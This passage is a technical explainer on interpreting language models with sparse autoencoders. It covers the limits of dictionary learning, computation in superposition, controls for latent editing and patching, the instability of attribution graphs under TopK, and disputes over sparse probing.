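This is exact when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At 1, 2 and 3, the neurons' values are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), so they vary in three dimensions. The rest of the model receives only their weighted sum, with weights (1, 2, 2). Moving the neurons' values along (2, −1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The training objective of an autoencoder on the neurons doesn't favor the direction (1, 2, 2), although the gradient of the output would give it directly. An autoencoder on the residual stream partly avoids this problem, since the MLP adds only the weighted sum to the stream, but this doesn't help with the other two problems.

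### Replies to the argument

Unlike the animal-drawing model, a language model has a huge number of tasks, and any one text involves only a few of them. Furriness and tail length may both matter whenever the model describes an animal, but neither matters when it writes code. Variables that are dense within one task can therefore be sparse over all texts. The limited size of the dictionary also makes latents for whole combinations of variables less likely. If there are 1,000 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common combinations, a dictionary needs 50,000 latents for the variables but a million for the combinations. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents has room for all the variables but not all the combinations, although it could still give latents to the most common combinations and leave out the rest.

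Training also favors using many of the regularities in the data, because they help the model predict the next token. Many latents therefore plausibly match something the model has learned, but we can't tell from this which ones do.

In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader argues that the exact division into features matters less than knowing which concepts the model represents. If every red thing is a square or a circle, one can recover the effect of "red" from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". This works only for combinations that the dictionary contains, so it would not have predicted the unicorn.

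The post's reply is that the model's raw neurons also contain all the information, but divided in the wrong way, and that finding the right division is the whole job. The post concedes that its argument doesn't prove that methods based on activations must fail. Its examples show what could go wrong, but not how often it does.

The most practical reply is to edit a latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, but this can succeed even when the latent is not a variable in the model's computation. In the drawing model, raising "elephant" and lowering "giraffe" would turn a giraffe into an elephant because it would set all fifty numbers to an elephant's values, even though the model doesn't compute with an "elephant" variable. A more discriminating test would change one number, such as tail length, and check that the drawing changes in the same way for many animals, including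 ones absent from the autoencoder's training data.

### Training on more than one place in the model

Several methods give the dictionary more information about the computation. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict the output of a component, such as an MLP, from its input. A crosscoder learns latents that reconstruct the activations at several layers together. An end-to-end autoencoder is trained on the model's final output, so it should preserve what affects that output.

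These methods help with some of the problems. If an MLP ignores part of its input, a latent for that part does not help a transcoder predict the output. But a component can also pass unused structure along unchanged. Suppose it only rotates its input by a matrix R. If a transcoder has the same latent values as an autoencoder and rotates each of its directions, its error is

‖Rx − Σ fᵢRdᵢ‖ = ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖

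The transcoder and the autoencoder are trained with the same error and the same penalty, so the transcoder's objective does no more than the autoencoder's to prevent a "red square" latent or a set of latents along an unused curve. A crosscoder trained on activations from before and after the rotation has the same problem. In the x² example, a transcoder would need to combine several latents to approximate one curved function.

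An end-to-end autoencoder would drop a regularity that never affects the output. In the drawing model, however, a single "giraffe" latent reproduces every drawing of a giraffe, and one active latent is sparser than fifty, so training would still favour it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* calls these methods steps in the right direction, but expresses doubt that any of them in its basic form handles all the paper's examples.

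### Computation in superposition

Even a correct list of stored features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from others. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that computes many more features than it has neurons. The layer takes yes-or-no features as inputs and computes the AND of every pair, such as "duck and capybara".

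The simple solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes

ReLU(duck + capybara − 1)

One way to compute whether two features are both present is to give each pair of features its own neuron, which outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from the sum, so a neuron becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. To find out whether a duck and a capybara are both present, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

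Take 1,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About ten are connected to both "duck" and "capybara". Suppose that exactly one of these ten is also connected to "goose":

| Features present | Values of the ten neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | all 0 | 0 |
| Duck and capybara | all 1 | 1 |
| Duck and goose | one is 1, nine are 0 | 0.1 |
| Duck, capybara and goose | one is 2, nine are 1 | 1.1 |

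The average is always close to the right answer, and a threshold at 0.5 makes it exact. Every neuron takes part in thousands of pairs, so no single neuron stands for "duck and capybara". Sparsity is essential because more active features would switch on more of the ten neurons by accident. At this size, about 20 of the 499,500 pairs would by chance share no neuron, so averaging could not recover their AND.

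Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large version works for every pair. If each input has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor in this bound, the eighth power of the logarithm, is already about 25 billion for a million features. The bound therefore describes growth at very large sizes and cannot be used to estimate the width of a practical layer. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Errors can accumulate over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that restore the features to clean values.

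Adler and Shavit's square-root bound on width in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also limits n neurons to roughly n²/log n output features, because the weights have to specify what the network computes. A fixed number of layers with n neurons each has about n² weights, and specifying an arbitrary order for m outputs takes about m log m bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m log m cannot grow faster than n².

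For 1,000 neurons, n²/log n is about 145,000, less than the 499,500 pairs in the example. The two results are compatible whatever the unknown constant factor is because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any chosen list of outputs, while the construction computes one fixed set, all the pairs.

Training may not find such a solution. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons trained to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. It seemed to do better than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, but later experiments traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared, and a network trained with ordinary squared error handled only half the inputs.

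In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Shi and colleagues trained a version of this network on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily. For two outputs, errors of 1 and 0 have a lower total squared error than two errors of 0.8 (1 against 1.28), but a higher total fourth power (1 against 0.82). They report that each input now used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the largest output moved with it in every pair they tested. This is good evidence of computation in superposition in that network, but the result depended on the loss, so it does not establish that language models compute in the same way.

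A residual-stream dictionary trained after a layer that computes the conjunction of "duck" and "capybara" might contain latents for "duck", "capybara" and "duck and capybara". These latents would not show which neurons computed the conjunction, how they controlled interference, or whether any later layer uses the result. The conjunction might even be a side effect, since Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP with random weights makes every AND readable by a suitable linear probe. They conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, and they urge caution about how many sparse autoencoder latents the model uses.

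### Editing one latent

The basic test is to change a latent's value while leaving everything else at that position alone. Let h be the activation, z the latent values, D the matrix of dictionary directions and e the reconstruction error, so that h = b_d + Dz + e. After changing the latent values to z′, one puts the error back:

h′ = b_d + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The model then continues its forward pass from h′. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because replacing h with b_d + Dz′ would also remove the error e, making it unclear whether the change to the latent or the missing error caused the effect.

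In a simple example, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, but only the first three affect the output, a score g = h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃. The activation is (2, 1, 0.5) in these coordinates and zero elsewhere. One latent points along the first coordinate and another along the second. Their values are 1.8 and 0.8 because an L1 penalty has reduced each by 0.2. With b_d = 0, the reconstruction is (1.8, 0.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.2, 0.5).

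| Edit | New activation | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Same latent values, error kept | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Same latent values, error dropped | (1.8, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| First latent set to 0, error kept | (0.2, 1, 0.5) | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| First latent set to 0, error dropped | (0, 0.8, 0) | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| First latent set to 1.2, error kept | (1.4, 1, 0.5) | 1.4 | −0.6 |

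A null edit leaves the latent values unchanged. It must have no effect when the error is kept, so running one also tests the code for bugs. With the error dropped, a null edit lowers the score by 1.0, which accounts for the difference between −2.8 and −1.8. Removing the whole feature would lower the score by 2.0, but the real edit with the error kept lowers it by only 1.8, because the 0.2 lost to shrinkage stays in the error.

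The researcher should next add random vectors of the same length as the edit. In the example, a random vector of length 1.8 typically changes the score by about 1.8 × √6/√512, or 0.19, so the effect of the latent is about nine times larger. This control is easy to pass because most random vectors have only a small component along the few directions that affect the score. A harder comparison is to make an edit of the same length to another latent that is active at the same position.

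The new value should also be one that occurs naturally. If the first latent is 1.2 on a similar prompt, the edit in the last row is more informative than raising it to 50. Zero is a common value for a sparse latent, but setting it to zero can still create an unusual combination with the other latents. Very small edits can also mislead. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to an activation hardly affected GPT-2 small's output, which they treat as weak evidence of error correction. Testing several values distinguishes a latent that has no effect from one whose edit was too small.

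Removing a feature can also have no effect because of redundancy. If a later layer takes the maximum of two signals and the two are equal, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Removing both at once would reveal their effect.

### Patching through an unused pathway

An edit can change the answer in the expected way without following the route that the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with three coordinates, building on a 2024 argument by Makelov and others. The activations for two prompts are

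h_A = (2, 0, 1) and h_B = (0, 0, 0)

and later layers compute h₂ + h₃. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is zero on both prompts. The third normally carries the difference, giving an output of 1 for A and 0 for B.

Suppose a researcher finds the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patches it by copying the activation's component along v from A into B. The inner product of v with h_A − h_B is √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0). This raises the output for B from 0 to 1, its value for A. The third coordinate has not changed, so the test only seems to have found the variable behind the answer. The patch took a signal from a coordinate that later layers ignore and wrote part of it to a coordinate that the model doesn't normally use.

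Testing each coordinate separately exposes this. Copying the first coordinate alone gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Copying the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both prompts. Only the third produces the change when copied alone. Checking whether the patched values occur on real prompts would also help, since the patched activation has a 1 in a coordinate that is always 0 on those prompts.

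The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the answer. An autoencoder trained on these two prompts would more likely learn (2, 0, 1)/√5, the direction in which they differ, and patching it would turn B into A exactly. But that direction mixes a coordinate the model uses with one it doesn't use, so the successful patch doesn't show which coordinate matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that trained dictionaries generally have this fault.

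### Effects of latents on later layers

Latents vary greatly in the size of their effect, and the weights predict some of this variation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes most. They counted a latent as semantic if these tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". About a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B counted as semantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last layer. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of a chosen layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the exact percentages.

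They then set 100 semantic latents per layer to zero, each on the prompt where it was most active. As a control, they removed a non-semantic latent active at the same position, with an edit of the same length. Removing the semantic latent changed the score of the token it most promotes more than removing the control did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

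The intervention shows that not every edit of this size has the same effect. But the test favours the semantic latents, because Liu and Deng chose them for their direct effect on particular tokens and then measured that effect. The test is less informative about latents that work by directing attention or supplying input to a later MLP. Using the most activating prompt also gives larger effects than an average text would.

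Makelov and colleagues test the dictionary as a whole on a task. For prompts that GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary" instead of "John", they measure how much more likely the model is to output "Mary" than "John". They check whether the reconstruction is sufficient by using it in place of the activation. To check whether it is necessary, they replace the activation with its average plus the reconstruction error, which leaves out only what the latents contribute on that prompt.

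The normal difference between the two names' log-probabilities is about 3.3. Suppose it falls to 0.3 with the average alone and to 0.9 with the average plus the error. The error restores 0.6 of the lost 3.0, or 20%, so it contains information that the model uses for the task. Makelov and colleagues would give this dictionary a necessity score of 0.8. A dictionary can pass the first test and do worse on the second if the error repeats some of the information in the latents.

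### Attribution graphs and the reconstruction error

An attribution graph is meant to show how latents at one layer affect latents at the next. Each edge is a derivative that measures how much a later latent's input changes for a small change in an earlier latent. The usual graph includes only latents that are already active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested what happens when an edit changes which latents are active.

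On five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The latents that became active or inactive accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in latent values, and the usual graph did not predict that any would become active. On one Pythia-70M pair, the graph's predictions had a median error of 74% of the actual change. Predicting every latent's input and then reapplying the TopK rule reduced the error to 12%. On a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose latents rise gradually from zero, the usual graph's error was 7.5%.

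Most of the instability comes from the TopK rule. With k = 1 and two latents whose directions are perpendicular, the autoencoder keeps only the first latent for the activation (1.00, 0.99), so the reconstruction is (1.00, 0) and the error is (0, 0.99). If the activation moves slightly to (0.99, 1.00), the autoencoder keeps only the second, so the reconstruction is (0, 1.00) and the error is (0.99, 0). The activation has moved by only 0.014, but the reconstruction has moved by 1.41, and the error has moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

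Li found the same kind of cancellation in the Pythia models. The latents entering and leaving the TopK set produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's change in activation, and a change in the reconstruction error offset the excess. In a test of subject-verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted latent values at the later layer and kept the old reconstruction error. Although these values were more accurate than the usual graph's, they gave a worse prediction of the model's output, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

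Keeping the error fixed therefore correctly isolates an edit that the researcher chooses, but it does not reproduce what happens at a later layer when something upstream changes. In the small example, combining the new reconstruction with the old error gives (0, 1.99) instead of (0.99, 1.00). The problem was worse when Li followed an effect through two layers. Converting the change into latents at the middle layer and ignoring the change in the error there gave predictions that were off by 88% or more, while a calculation that stayed in the residual stream until the last layer was off by 5%.

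Different training seeds also give different graphs. Li trained autoencoders with six seeds and rewrote the latents of one run as sparse combinations of those of another. For the latents active in the first run, the rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the squared size of the original edges. This fell to 47% when the second run's graph contained only its own active latents, and adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the drop. Two runs can describe similar dependencies with different latents, and a missing edge can simply mean that a latent fell just below the cutoff. The comparison used one small model and one pair of layers, so the figures for larger models could be quite different.

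### The dispute over sparse probing

Researchers also disagree about whether classifiers work better on latents than on the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two sets of experiments on Gemma models. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported good results for classifiers trained on latents, compared with classifiers trained on the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let probes on the original activations combine many tokens with learned weights, and much of the apparent advantage of latents combined over tokens disappeared. Some of that advantage therefore came from using more of the text. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this may not explain the whole disagreement.

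Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result for steering. In a benchmark that tests whether a model can be steered to answer in a chosen language, directions computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while directions computed from latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the dictionary.

Comparing a latent with an ordinary probe does not establish which variables the model uses. The latent could do worse because the probe is trained on labels and combines many directions, even if the model uses the latent's direction. The latent could also do better while tracking a property that no later layer uses, just as a probe can find the AND of two features in a layer with random weights.
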